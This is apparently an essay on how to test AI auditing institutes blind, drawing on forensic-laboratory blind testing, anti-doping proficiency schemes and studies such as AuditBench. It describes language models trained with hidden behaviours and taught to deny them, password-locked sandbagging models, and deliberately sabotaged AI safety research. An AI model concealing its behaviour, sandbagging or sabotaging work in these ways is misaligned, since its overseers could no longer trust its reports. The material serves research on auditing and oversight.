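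The same reasoning applies to evaluators. Suppose there are $n$ kinds of implanted behaviour and a test covers $m$ of them. Developing a good method for one kind takes effort $c$, and being able to handle a kind that appears in the test is worth $R$ to the evaluator. For simplicity, assume the evaluator cares only about the test.

- If the organiser announces the kinds, the evaluator prepares for those $m$ as long as $R > c$, and ignores the rest.
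- If the organiser keeps them secret, each kind has a chance of $m/n$ of appearing, so preparing for it is worth $(m/n)R$ on average. The evaluator prepares for all $n$ kinds if this is more than $c$, and for none if it is less.

Secrecy therefore produces more learning when $c < (m/n)R$, and less when $(m/n)R < c < R$.

For example, suppose there are 50 kinds of behaviour, the test covers five of them, and $R$ is worth 100 days of staff time. If the organiser keeps those five secret, preparing for any one kind is worth ten days on average. If each method takes six days to develop, the evaluator prepares for all 50 kinds under secrecy, but for only the five in the test if the organiser announces them. If each method takes 30 days, the evaluator prepares for none under secrecy, but still for the five if they are announced.

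Lazear concludes that announcing the exact requirements suits people who find learning difficult, while a vaguer standard works better for more able students. A large AI evaluation institute with plenty of staff and software would probably learn more from a secret test, while a new institute in a small country might learn more from an announced one.

An organiser could also compromise by publishing a list of $k$ kinds and testing a secret selection of $m$. Preparing for a listed kind is then worth $(m/k)R$, so the evaluator prepares for the whole list as long as $k < mR/c$. If each method takes 20 days in the example above, the limit is 25 kinds. With a list of 20, the evaluator would prepare for all 20, compared with five under full announcement and none under complete secrecy. The organiser could lengthen the list by making more depend on the result, but that would also tempt the evaluator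 more to give test models special handling.

The simple model probably makes secrecy look worse than it is. Real evaluators want to find dangerous behaviour for its own sake, so they would keep learning even if a test became unpredictable. A method developed for one kind of behaviour may also help with others, which would reduce the work of preparing for each.

But keeping the list of behaviours secret does not hide how the organiser made the models, so an evaluator's methods can come to depend on that even if every test uses a new behaviour.

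### How construction changes the score

The best evidence on this comes from *AuditBench*, a public collection of 56 test models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built it by implanting 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a public model from Meta. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, a model may favour Russia's interests in policy discussions or give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

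The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. For the first group of models, the training data included 3,000 conversations in which an AI displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second group learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional AI called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. These models then played the part of PRISM-4.

Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked. In their plain-language summary, Sheshadri and colleagues report confession rates of about 51% for document-trained models and 9% for conversation-trained ones. They therefore trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of concealing them.

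An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then examined each model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another AI model counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues did this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, so each set's overall score is based on 896 runs.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with plain conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool uses a second AI to write up to 100 varied openings at a time, which the model then continues as raw text outside any conversation. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with plain conversation, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

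Almost all of the improvement came from the document-trained models. On these, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs against the weaker concealment and 82.6% against the stronger. Since each of the four groups contains 14 models, the overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of about 31% on the conversation-trained models. The tool probably did better on the document-trained models because a model trained on documents about itself tends to produce similar documents when asked to continue a text.

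The same agent, with the same tool, could therefore score about 85%, 58% or 31%, depending on whether the organiser used only document-trained models, an equal mixture, or only conversation-trained ones.

A league table built from one kind of test model could mislead a government. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment, an evaluator using the best tool would score 86.6%, compared with 40.2% for one using plain conversation. On conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment, nine of the 12 added tools lowered the agent's score, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A government that saw only the first comparison would think the first evaluator was far better than the second, and other participants would have good reason to copy the first evaluator's tool.

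It is hard to say which group better represents a dangerous real model. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which configuration comes closest to future leading models, and they recommend testing tools on many types of model. They also expect their models to be easier to examine than models whose problems have more diffuse origins, because narrow training leaves readable traces.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) found a similar dependence in tools that read a model's internal workings. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, they made 61 small test models with seven training techniques. How easily the tools found a behaviour depended on the technique, the behaviour, the original model and the way the training data was produced. Large differences remained after they allowed for how strongly each model showed its behaviour. Models made in more realistic ways, such as by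 including the behaviour in the model's ordinary later training, were often harder to interpret.

This suggests that test models are too easy, as the cultured fungi in laboratory tests may have been. But a badly made test model can also be too hard. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines a released set of small models that each follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. Their training had taught them to answer with a single "yes" or "no" and had damaged their ability to do anything else. One gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, so an investigator lacked an obvious source of evidence.

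Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models on the same rules with a gentler technique, and most of the lost abilities came back. They then compared how well nine tools worked on the old and new versions. One tool, the logit lens, shows which words rank as most likely partway through a model's calculation. It tended to improve most on the models that had recovered the most general knowledge and conversational ability. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, it also worked better on the less damaged ones.

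These studies used models with one or two billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size for larger models. The results still mean that an organiser cannot assume its test models are, if anything, easier to evaluate than real ones, or correct every participant's score by a fixed amount.

### Models kept back from development

Software developers often guard against this problem by tuning a system on one set of cases and testing it on another. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing their tools, which included choosing how strongly to alter a model's activations. These 12 models covered six of the 14 behaviours, each implanted in both ways, with only the weaker concealment.

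The separation seems to have been incomplete, because the published success rates appear to cover all 56 models, including the 12 used for development. One of the paper's two showcase examples is also a development model, document-trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in one of 16 runs with plain conversation and in eight of 16 with a tool that labels patterns in the activations. That may be a real improvement, but the other example, a model that favours Anthropic staff, is stronger evidence because nobody had tuned the tools on that behaviour. With the best tool for it, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the weaker concealment.

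To save money, the team had tuned its tools by checking whether their output contained useful evidence, without running the whole agent. Some tools did well on this check but then failed to help the agent. One summary accurately described a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery. An organiser should therefore score the evaluator's finished report, since tools that do well separately may not lead to a correct finding.

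Now that AuditBench is public, its list of behaviours is also a risk. An evaluator that knew the 14 behaviours could submit any ten of them without examining the model and be right 71% of the time, which beats the best tool's 58%. The agent in the study did not have the list, but a future agent might know it if its training data included the paper.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful check. The auditors, 25 people and nine AI models, examined records of research and had to decide whether the researcher had deliberately spoiled the work. One researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach wrong conclusions. The human auditors could use AI assistants and had 90 minutes for each record.

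The team developed the AI auditors' instructions by trying many versions on the first four experiments. This could have inflated the AI scores, so the team recalculated every result without those experiments. The table gives two measures. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen report on a sabotaged record expressed more suspicion than a randomly chosen report on an honest one, so guessing would give 0.50. Identification is the average score for naming the most serious acts of sabotage, with half marks for a partial answer.

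| | Discrimination, all ten experiments | Discrimination, without the first four | Identification, all ten | Identification, without the first four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human auditors | 0.59 | 0.51 | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.74 | 0.75 | 38% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 44% | 54% |

If the instructions had come to fit the first four experiments better than the rest, the AI scores should have fallen when those four were excluded, but they rose slightly. The remaining six experiments might have been easier, but that is less likely because the human auditors did a little worse on them. With only six experiments, such small differences are weak evidence.

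This check can show whether the instructions were overfitted to four particular experiments, but it would miss overfitting to the habits of the researcher who planned the sabotage in all ten. Instructions that suited those habits would have worked just as well on the other six. Shenoy and colleagues also told human auditors the right answer after each record, so the auditors could have learned those habits too. Their accuracy did not improve with practice, though few of them examined many records.

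### False alarms and clean controls

All 56 AuditBench models have an implanted behaviour, so the collection cannot measure false alarms. The scoring also does not penalise the nine wrong guesses that may accompany a right one. An evaluator that developed its methods on such a test would learn to suspect every model. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose always reporting an auditor's detection performance alongside its false-alarm rate.

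One exercise shows how much clean controls can change the result. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with two partners. A model is "sandbagging" when it conceals its true abilities. One team of three or four people prepared five models, and another team of the same size had to say which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks. The second team knew it was in an exercise and had prepared most of its methods beforehand.

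Two of the five models sandbagged, doing worse on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Each had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, which proved it had the hidden ability. The other three were clean controls, which could have harmless oddities, such as switching languages, but could not score more than five points below the model they came from.

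In the first phase, the investigating team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models further. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and flagging all three clean controls. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours with the same models and could train them. It still did not know its first result, and it classified two of the five correctly.

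The team would have scored three out of five by flagging no models and two out of five by flagging all of them, so the total score is a poor summary. A test with only the two sandbagging models would have given the team 50% in the first phase and would not have revealed its worst problem.

Five models are too few to say much about this team's ability. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from one team and the ten models in their practice and final games. But the result does show that a team can know it is being tested, spend 240 hours on five models and still do badly, which special handling would not have prevented.

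The practice game is more relevant to teaching to the test. It used five simpler models and allowed 40 person-hours. The team's methods mostly worked, although it missed one of the two sandbagging models. A proficiency test made from those simpler models would have made the same team look much better. The organisers deliberately made the final models harder, so the team's worse results on them do not show that it had fitted its methods to the practice models.

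Taylor and colleagues note that a test model could also be harder to catch than a real one if it was trained directly to sandbag, as a malicious developer might do, and the real one came to sandbag by accident. But they warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to bring out than those a model hides for its own reasons. A score from this game could therefore underrate some methods and overrate others.

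The research-record study gives a better measurement of false alarms because it included 49 human audits of honest work. At a threshold of 50% confidence, auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged records (55%) and 17 of 49 honest ones (35%). Shenoy and colleagues had told them that half the records were sabotaged. If only 1% were sabotaged and the auditors flagged records at the same rates, 10,000 audits would produce about 55 correct flags and 3,435 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 60 would be correct. Auditors who knew that sabotage was rare would probably flag fewer records.

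A test for AI evaluators needs many clean controls to measure their false-alarm rates. If an evaluator examines three clean controls and raises no false alarms, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5%, it would have to examine 59 clean controls without a false alarm. A single round is unlikely to include that many, so an organiser would have to combine results over several years, or from several evaluators that use the same tools.

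The organiser must also make the clean controls carefully. If every model with an implanted behaviour has had extra training and every clean control is an unmodified public model, an evaluator can pass by detecting extra training. That evaluator would raise false alarms about ordinary specialist models, and might miss a dangerous behaviour that arose during a model's main training. A better control would go through the same extra training with harmless material, such as invented documents about an AI that behaves normally.

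### Designing the rounds

New test models are fairly easy to make. AuditBench's production was largely automated, with AI models writing the documents and conversations, and the training adjusted only a small set of added weights. An organiser with a similar system could make new models for every round. However, training a new behaviour with the same system would produce a familiar type of model, and tools that suit document-trained models would still suit it.

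The organiser therefore needs to vary how the test models are built as well as which behaviours they contain. It could use different original models, ways of implanting a behaviour, sources of training data and methods of concealment, and ask several teams with different habits to build the models. It should then publish a separate score for each type of model. If an evaluator finds 85% of behaviours in one type and 31% in another, an average of 58% would hide its weakness on the second.

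Wang and colleagues suggest checks that would help an organiser reject badly made test models. The organiser can measure whether a test model has kept the original's general knowledge and quality of conversation, whether an AI judge can tell the two models' reasoning apart, and whether differences in activations reveal the subject of the training. They also advise against adding chat data indiscriminately. Some of the conversation-trained models with added chat data conversed worse and reasoned less naturally, so mixing in unrelated material to hide the traces of training can make a test model worse.

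Their preferred repair is to average the weights of the original and trained models:

$$W_{\text{test}} = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}.$$

With $q = 1$, the test model has the full implanted behaviour and any damage that came with it. As $q$ falls towards 0, the behaviour fades and the model becomes more like the original, so the organiser has to find a value that keeps the behaviour strong enough and the model close enough to the original. All these checks assume that a realistic model with a hidden flaw would otherwise resemble an ordinary one. That seems sensible, but nobody has a collection of naturally dangerous models to check it against.

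To measure teaching to the test directly, the organiser could include four groups of models in each round:

| | Construction used in earlier rounds | New construction |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour used in earlier rounds** | Shows how well the evaluator handles familiar material | A lower score suggests methods that depend on the construction |
| **New behaviour** | A lower score suggests methods that depend on the list of behaviours | Comes closest to an unknown flaw in an unfamiliar model |

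New material may also be harder, which would lower scores without any overfitting. To estimate this effect, the organiser could run an old investigator agent, built before the earlier rounds, on all four groups. Suppose a participant finds 80% of behaviours in the familiar group and 50% in the entirely new group, while the old agent finds 45% and 40%. The old agent's five-point drop suggests that greater difficulty accounts for roughly five points of the participant's 30-point drop. Most of the other 25 points would then be due to the participant's methods fitting the familiar material better than the new material.

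With five models in each group, one participant's scores would be too noisy for this comparison. Pooling results from eight participants would give 40 attempts per group, though these would not be fully independent because everyone examined the same models. The pooled figure would still be useful. If most institutes use the same few public tools, those tools probably fit the test models equally well or badly for all of them, and a government would want to know that before comparing institutes.

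An organiser also has to decide what to reveal after each round. Evaluators need to know what they missed to improve, but a kind of behaviour or construction is no longer new once the organiser has explained it. One solution is to explain and retire most of the models, but keep a few kinds unreleased from year to year and report only a total score for those. Evaluators would learn nothing from missing one of the unreleased kinds, but they would find it harder to raise their score on those kinds by studying past tests.

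None of this would show directly how an evaluator performs on real models, because the organiser made all the material. Developers could help by supplying early versions of real models that contain accidental faults, which the developers corrected before release. Nobody designed those faults, so an evaluator's methods would have had less chance to adapt to them. Such models would be scarce, and they could not serve as fault-free controls, because a developer that has found one fault cannot rule out others.

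## How blind testing is run, and how it fails

Realistic test material does little to prevent special handling if it arrives in a parcel marked as a test. To run a blind test, the organiser also has to submit the material as part of the laboratory's ordinary work and conceal that it is a test until the laboratory reports the result.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, has run blind tests since 2015. It is independent of the police and was set up after what *Science, evidence, law, and justice* calls "a notorious public failure of justice" involving the city's crime laboratory. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the programme worked up to the end of 2018.

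### How a false case enters the queue

The Center's Quality Division runs the programme. It is separate from the laboratory sections and reports to senior management, so its staff do not analyse the cases they prepare. A false drink-driving case goes through these steps:

1. Quality Division staff invent a suspect. The name and birth date come from a fake-name website, the address from an online map of Houston, and the driving licence number follows the Texas format. The case number is a real one from the police records system, generated close to the date of the supposed offence.
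2. They buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the seller's labels and put three tubes into the kit that police officers use. They fill in the form and seal the kit with an officer's initials.
3. They enter the case in the police evidence system and take the kit to the police property room, where it gets a barcode. Blood kits then travel to the laboratory the same day without anyone having to ask for an analysis.
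4. An analyst, chosen at random, tests the blood and reports the result.
5. The Quality Division compares the result with the seller's figure. The case passes if the reported concentration, plus or minus its stated uncertainty, includes that figure.

Most other kinds of evidence need a request from a police officer, whose name the analyst can see. At first, the Quality Division emailed an officer to ask for one. Since 2017, its staff have been able to submit requests themselves, in the names of officers who have agreed to this, through a computer system that hides the test from everyone else in the laboratory. They then tell the officer about the case, because an analyst might call with a question and become suspicious if the officer had never heard of it.

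Some managers also know which cases are false. In the firearms section, they make the false evidence and judge the results. In the drugs section, supervisors choose which analysts get the false cases. Hundl and colleagues do not explain how the Center withdraws a finished report on a false case, but any programme like this needs a way to stop such a report from reaching a prosecutor.

By 2018, the Houston Forensic Science Center aimed for blind cases to equal about 5% of each section's monthly work, a total of about 850 cases a year. The programme is now smaller. Slides from the Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) show about 362 blind cases submitted in 2025, against a goal of 348.

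Blind cases do not replace open tests. Under the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Quality Manual* (2025), each discipline must still take an outside proficiency test every year if one is available. A section may count a blind case as formal monitoring, but it must then set the pass criteria in advance and tell the accrediting body within 30 days if the result is wrong. The other blind cases appear to be handled internally.

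### How often analysts recognised the tests

Between September 2015 and December 2018, the Quality Division submitted 973 cases. Analysts completed 901 by the end of that period and recognised 51 of those (5.7%) as tests. The 901 include 40 "blind verifications", in which a second firearms examiner repeats a comparison without seeing the first examiner's conclusion. The table excludes these cases because the examiners knew about the arrangement.

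| Type of work | Completed | Recognised | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol and toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Comparing fingerprints | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| DNA, digital devices, audio and video | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 861 | 51 | 5.9% |

Analysts often recognised a blind test from its materials. The Quality Division first used pure drugs from a commercial supplier, which did not look like the drugs sold on Houston's streets. Its samples were more convincing after the police began supplying seized drugs that were due for destruction. One firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's reference collection, and another thought the fired evidence looked "too clean". A third guessed correctly that she was being tested because a gun "smelled familiar",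 although she had never examined it. A fingerprint analyst noticed prints on a crowbar in places where nobody would normally hold one.

The Center encourages analysts to report cases they suspect are blind tests. An analyst who is right and explains the clue gets a Starbucks gift card, and one who is wrong pays $1. If the card were worth $5, an analyst would gain on average by reporting any case with a better than one in six chance of being a blind test. The explanations give the Quality Division plenty of information for making blind cases harder to spot.

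However, Hundl and colleagues say that the reward also made analysts "hyperaware" of the programme. An analyst looking out for tests may take extra care over any case that seems odd, including real ones. Hundl and colleagues do not report the number of wrong guesses, which would show how often analysts mistook real cases for tests. The 51 recognised cases are also a minimum, since an analyst could suspect a test without saying so.

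### What the satisfactory results show

The Center judged all 901 completed cases satisfactory. The 381 toxicology cases had no failures, which would put the true failure rate for toxicology below about 0.8% at 95% confidence. These results apply only to samples like those tested, many of which were fairly easy. For instance, each DNA case contained material from only one person, but real evidence can contain a mixture.

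Some of the pass criteria were also lenient. Touching an object does not always leave a usable fingerprint, so an analyst who found none could still pass by using the right sequence of techniques. This is fair to the analyst, but it means a laboratory could pass despite missing a usable print.

Some results differed from what the Quality Division expected. An analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, because the Quality Division had contaminated the sample while preparing it. In another case, an analyst found no PCP on a cigarette that had been dipped in it, probably because the solution was too weak, and a supervisor's repeat analysis confirmed the result. The Center attributed all of these differences to sample preparation. That may well be correct, but a laboratory that investigates its own tests has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation.

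Two of the cases revealed faults in the laboratory's procedures. In one, an analyst copying text messages from a telephone by hand recorded only parts of them. In the other, a supervisor and an analyst overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint work on a drugs package, and the drug analysis went ahead without the fingerprint work. The Center rewrote its instructions for copying messages and added another check for the box. An open test would probably not have revealed the second fault, because open tests seldom go through the normal request system.

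Unlike the blood lead researchers, Houston has not published a comparison with matching open samples, so its results do not show whether its analysts give open tests special handling.

### When the answer is "inconclusive"

The firearms section shows how much a score can depend on the scoring rules. Its examiners compare marks on fired bullets and cartridge cases, and can answer "identification" (the same gun), "elimination" (different guns) or "inconclusive". *Blind testing in firearms* covers 51 blind cases reported between December 2015 and June 2021, which included 529 comparisons for which the organiser knew whether the items came from the same gun.

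| Truth | Identification | Elimination | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun (386 comparisons) | 267 | 0 | 119 (31%) |
| Different guns (143 comparisons) | 0 | 37 | 106 (74%) |

The examiners made no false identifications or false eliminations in 529 comparisons. They were right in all 304 comparisons where they reached a conclusion, so their accuracy was 100% if inconclusive answers are excluded and 57% if they are counted as failures.

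The Center does not treat inconclusive answers as errors. It compares them to an instrument's detection limit, the concentration below which the instrument cannot measure a drug. A damaged bullet may lack enough detail, and an examiner forced to choose would sometimes choose wrongly. The pattern of answers partly supports this. Examiners gave inconclusive answers for 62% of bullet comparisons but only 22% of cartridge-case comparisons. Cartridge cases give examiners more to compare, because several parts of a gun mark them, while only the barrel marks a bullet. The Center also deliberately chose difficult material.

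But an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would never be marked wrong under this rule. To tell justified from excessive caution, the organiser has to decide in advance which items contain enough detail for a definite answer. The manager who prepared the evidence usually had a view on this but did not always write it down. In another 12 comparisons, the Center could not establish the right answer because nobody had marked the bullets with invisible ink or the marks had rubbed off.

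An inconclusive answer is also evidence about whether the guns were different. In these tests, inconclusive answers were about 2.4 times as common when the guns were different as when they were the same. At these rates, if a court initially thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, an inconclusive answer should raise the probability of different guns to about 71%. The figure for ordinary cases could be quite different, since the test material was unusually hard, but a defendant would want the court to know which possibility the answer favors.

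These answers are also agreed between two examiners, so they can hide an initial disagreement. Eight of the 40 blind verifications described by Hundl and colleagues led to discussions because the examiners had reached different conclusions. The examiners settled all eight without a third examiner.

### Schemes with an outside organiser

Houston's programme helps the laboratory find its own faults, but an outsider has to trust the laboratory to run the tests honestly. In anti-doping, an outside body, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), accredits the laboratories that test athletes' urine and blood, organises their proficiency tests, and can suspend a laboratory that fails. WADA calls its open tests "blind", because the laboratory does not know what is in the samples, and calls its blind tests "double-blind".

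Meija and Barroso (2023) report in *WADA External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) and its new statistical framework* that a laboratory receives 15 open samples a year, in three rounds of five, and five blind ones. The blind samples look the same as athletes' samples and come from the anti-doping organisations that send the laboratory real work.

WADA's *2027 International Standard for Laboratories* (2026) sets out when errors put a laboratory's accreditation at risk. An expert group must recommend suspension, or a ban on certain analyses, if within 12 months the laboratory has at least:

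- two false alarms or three misses on WADA's test samples;
- three false alarms or four misses on test samples and routine work together; or
- four errors of any kind on test samples and routine work together.

Errors with the same cause count as one. The recommendation follows even if the laboratory has already fixed the problem. The limits are stricter for false alarms, which could end an innocent athlete's career. If a single false alarm has had consequences for an athlete, the laboratory must stop the affected analyses immediately.

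A suspended laboratory must stop testing for all sports bodies that follow WADA's code, except for some blood work that the fault does not affect. It must arrange and pay for the transfer of unfinished samples to another laboratory. WADA announces the suspension publicly and can send extra test samples at the laboratory's expense. The laboratory has 21 days to appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. WADA can also add blind samples at a major event, and the laboratory must analyse them satisfactorily to carry out the event's testing.

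Five blind samples a year reveal little about one laboratory. A laboratory that gets one blind sample in ten wrong has a 59% chance of getting all five right. Combining the results of 30 laboratories would give 150 blind samples a year, enough to look for a large gap between open and blind performance across the whole system. It would not be enough to identify which laboratories cause the gap.

The scoring can also hide weaknesses. In one 2023 round, laboratories reported 1,350 measurements, and all were within three standard deviations of their targets. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about four would have fallen outside that range. Meija and Barroso take this as a sign that WADA's scoring method was too conservative, and describe a replacement that can detect a consistent bias across several samples.

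In US workplace drug testing, large transport employers had to send disguised urine specimens to their laboratories, at first equal to 3% of their real specimens and later 1%. The Department of Transportation dropped this requirement from January 2018, although the laboratories still had to pass open tests and inspections to keep their federal certification. Under guidelines that took effect in 2017, federal agencies that tested their own staff still had to send blind specimens at a rate of 3%, up to 400 a year.

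**Chemical weapons.** The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) relies on open tests to choose the laboratories that may analyse samples from its inspections. To qualify, a laboratory needs at least two A grades and one B in three successive tests. It has 15 days to identify the relevant chemicals in each set of samples, and it fails if it reports a chemical that is not there.

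This scheme has to satisfy governments that distrust each other, and it does so without disguising the tests. This can work partly because real samples are rare and extremely important. A laboratory that receives a sample from a suspected chemical attack will probably assign its best staff and repeat the analysis, just as it would in a test. Test results mislead outsiders much less when every real sample gets the same special handling. The OPCW also sends real samples to at least two qualified laboratories, which gives governments some protection if one laboratory makes a mistake or is under political pressure.

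### Leaks and inconsistent records

Anyone who delivers blind samples could tell the laboratory which ones are tests. AIMS, an alliance of sports federations, quotes a description of WADA's blind scheme that stresses the need for a "reliable group" of anti-doping organisations to deliver the samples. Those organisations also work with the laboratories, and an employee might think a warning would do no harm. A laboratory facing suspension would have good reason to ask for one.

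Details of a test can leak to the people being tested. In June 2003, guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee defeated all four mock attacks in an exercise, although computer simulations had predicted that they would clearly lose two. The site manager became suspicious and started an inquiry, and in 2004 the US Energy Department's inspector general reported that two of the guards had seen the simulations shortly before the exercise. The guards already knew that an exercise was coming, but the leak revealed the attack plans. The plant discovered the leak only because it had an independent prediction to compare with the result. A laboratory warned about a blind sample might produce an ordinary correct answer, which would raise no suspicion.

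Staff can also recognise a test from the records, even if nobody has told them about it. In Houston, a fingerprint examiner looked at the list of people who had handled an item and found that the Quality Division had collected it from the police property room. In another case, the Quality Division had created several blood kits at about the same time, and the analyst noticed their consecutive case numbers when they ended up in the same batch. Two drug analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same material and saw that their readings were almost identical. In each case, the clue was in how the false case related to other records, so the organiser could not have found it by inspecting the sample alone.

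The Quality Division has made some of its blind tests messier so that they look more like real evidence. Its staff had filled in forms too neatly, so they began to write with their non-dominant hands. They also found that they had to imitate the police's common mistakes in packaging and labelling. Hundl and colleagues point out that real evidence contains such mistakes far too often.

### Keeping false results out of live files

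A false case can do harm if its result enters a database that investigators use. Houston's analysts search unknown fingerprints against police records, and the Quality Division makes its tests with prints from staff volunteers. The volunteers' real identities are in the state and federal databases, so a search there could link a colleague to an invented burglary. To prevent this, the Quality Division added five sets of prints to the local database under false names. It also bases these tests only on property crimes and other non-violent offences, because the laboratory's procedures limit searches for such crimes to the local database.

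For DNA, the laboratory compares every unknown profile with an internal list of profiles from its staff and from purchased samples. This keeps the test profiles out of the national database, but it also ends the blind test before the database search. In firearms, police normally enter cartridge cases in a national ballistics database before sending them to the laboratory. The Center skips this step for false cases and imitates the packaging that would have resulted. These safeguards are sensible, but each leaves part of the normal process untested or gives the organiser another detail to fake.

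### Cost and consent

Materials for Houston's blind cases cost about $30,000 in 2018, compared with about $28,000 for the open tests the laboratory bought from outside. Blood tubes accounted for nearly all of the $30,000. Drugs and guns cost little or nothing, because the police donated items they were going to destroy or the laboratory already had suitable ones.

Staff time is probably the larger expense, and these figures don't include it. Five people in the Quality Division shared the work, though one did most of it, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time employees. The Center also needed access to police computer systems, which it could not have obtained with money alone. An organiser testing someone else's laboratory would have to persuade that laboratory's clients to provide similar access.

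Consent need not be a major obstacle to blind testing. Analysts can know that blind tests exist without knowing which cases are tests, as Houston's analysts do. The officers named on false requests have agreed to it, and the staff whose fingerprints the Center uses are volunteers. An organiser that hid the whole programme would risk losing the staff's trust when somebody discovered it.

Rechecking real samples, as Rej's programme did, rules out special handling and avoids inventing a case, but it raises the question of whether the donor must consent. Under WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2021), laboratories need an athlete's consent to use a stored sample for research but not for quality assurance, and in both cases they must first remove anything that could identify the athlete. The 2027 edition allows WADA to order a second analysis of such samples, including by a different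 laboratory. However, nobody knows for certain what a real sample contains, so a disagreement does not show which laboratory was wrong.

### Whether a few blind tests can deter special handling

A blind programme can discourage special handling even if it is too small to measure it. If any sample could be a test, a laboratory that takes care only with openly labelled tests risks failing a blind one. Whether that risk changes its behaviour depends on the number of blind tests and the consequences of failing one.

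Suppose extra care costs an amount $t$ per sample and reduces the chance of an unacceptable result by $d$. A fraction $f$ of samples are blind tests, and each failure costs the laboratory $F$. If the laboratory considers only its own costs, it will take the extra care with every sample when

$$f \times d \times F > t.$$

If extra care explains the whole gap in the blood lead study, $d$ is about 0.13. Suppose that care costs $5 per sample and 5% of samples are blind tests, which is Houston's target. The care is then worth its cost to the laboratory if a failure costs more than about $760. If five samples in 5,000 are blind, that threshold rises to about $38,000. A few blind tests can therefore be enough when a failure could lead to suspension, as in anti-doping, but the same number would have little effect on a laboratory that faced only a request to retrain its staff.

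Some experimental evidence supports deterrence. Hundl and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Cowan and Koppl as evidence that blind testing can reduce error rates by as much as 46%, depending on how biased the examiners are and what penalties they face. A working laboratory may respond differently. Houston's results cannot show whether blind testing reduced errors there, because there is no comparable record of its errors before the programme began.

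Deterrence also depends on how well the blind samples are disguised. If analysts recognise 6% of them, as in Houston, the samples that could expose special handling fall only from 5% to 4.7% of the analysts' work. If a quick look at the paperwork reveals every blind sample, that share falls to zero, and a heavier penalty only gives analysts more reason to look. The organiser may not notice, because the laboratory would do as well on blind samples as on open ones, just as it would if deterrence had worked.

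## Could AI evaluators be tested blind?

Houston can hide a fake case among the thousands of real ones its analysts handle each year. A national AI institute assesses perhaps 15 models a year, and its staff talk regularly to the models' developers, so nobody could slip in a whole test model without a developer's help. An organiser could still test part of the work blind, or check real assessments after the institute has finished them.

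### Five possible designs

The frequencies in this table are rough guesses for one institute.

| Design | What it covers | Who must know beforehand | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer submits a test model as a real candidate | Nearly everything, from the first meeting to the final report | The organiser, a few people at the developer, one senior official | One to four times a year |
| A developer resubmits an assessed model under a new name | Whether the evaluator gets the same result twice | The developer and one official | A few times a year |
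| Somebody adds transcripts with known answers to the grading queue | Grading only | One or two people who run the queue | Hundreds of transcripts a month |
| A second team re-runs a random share of finished assessments | All the technical work, on real models | Nobody | Two or three times a year |
| The evaluator takes an open test and hands over its logs | All the technical work, on a model it knows is a test | Everybody | One or two rounds a year |

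**A disguised candidate.** A cooperating developer has real engineers, a real launch date and a model of the right ability, so it can supply most of what an outside organiser would have to fake. It could train a behaviour into a copy of the model it is about to release. It would do better to send the altered copy first and the real candidate later, as an update, because an institute that received both at once could compare them and see what had changed. But the institute would then spend its first days on the wrong model, and institutes sometimes get less than a week with the real candidate.

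The institute could discover the test if someone at the developer disclosed it, or if the update behaved too differently from the first version. If the model never launched, that would be weaker evidence of a test. According to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that had never been released to the public.

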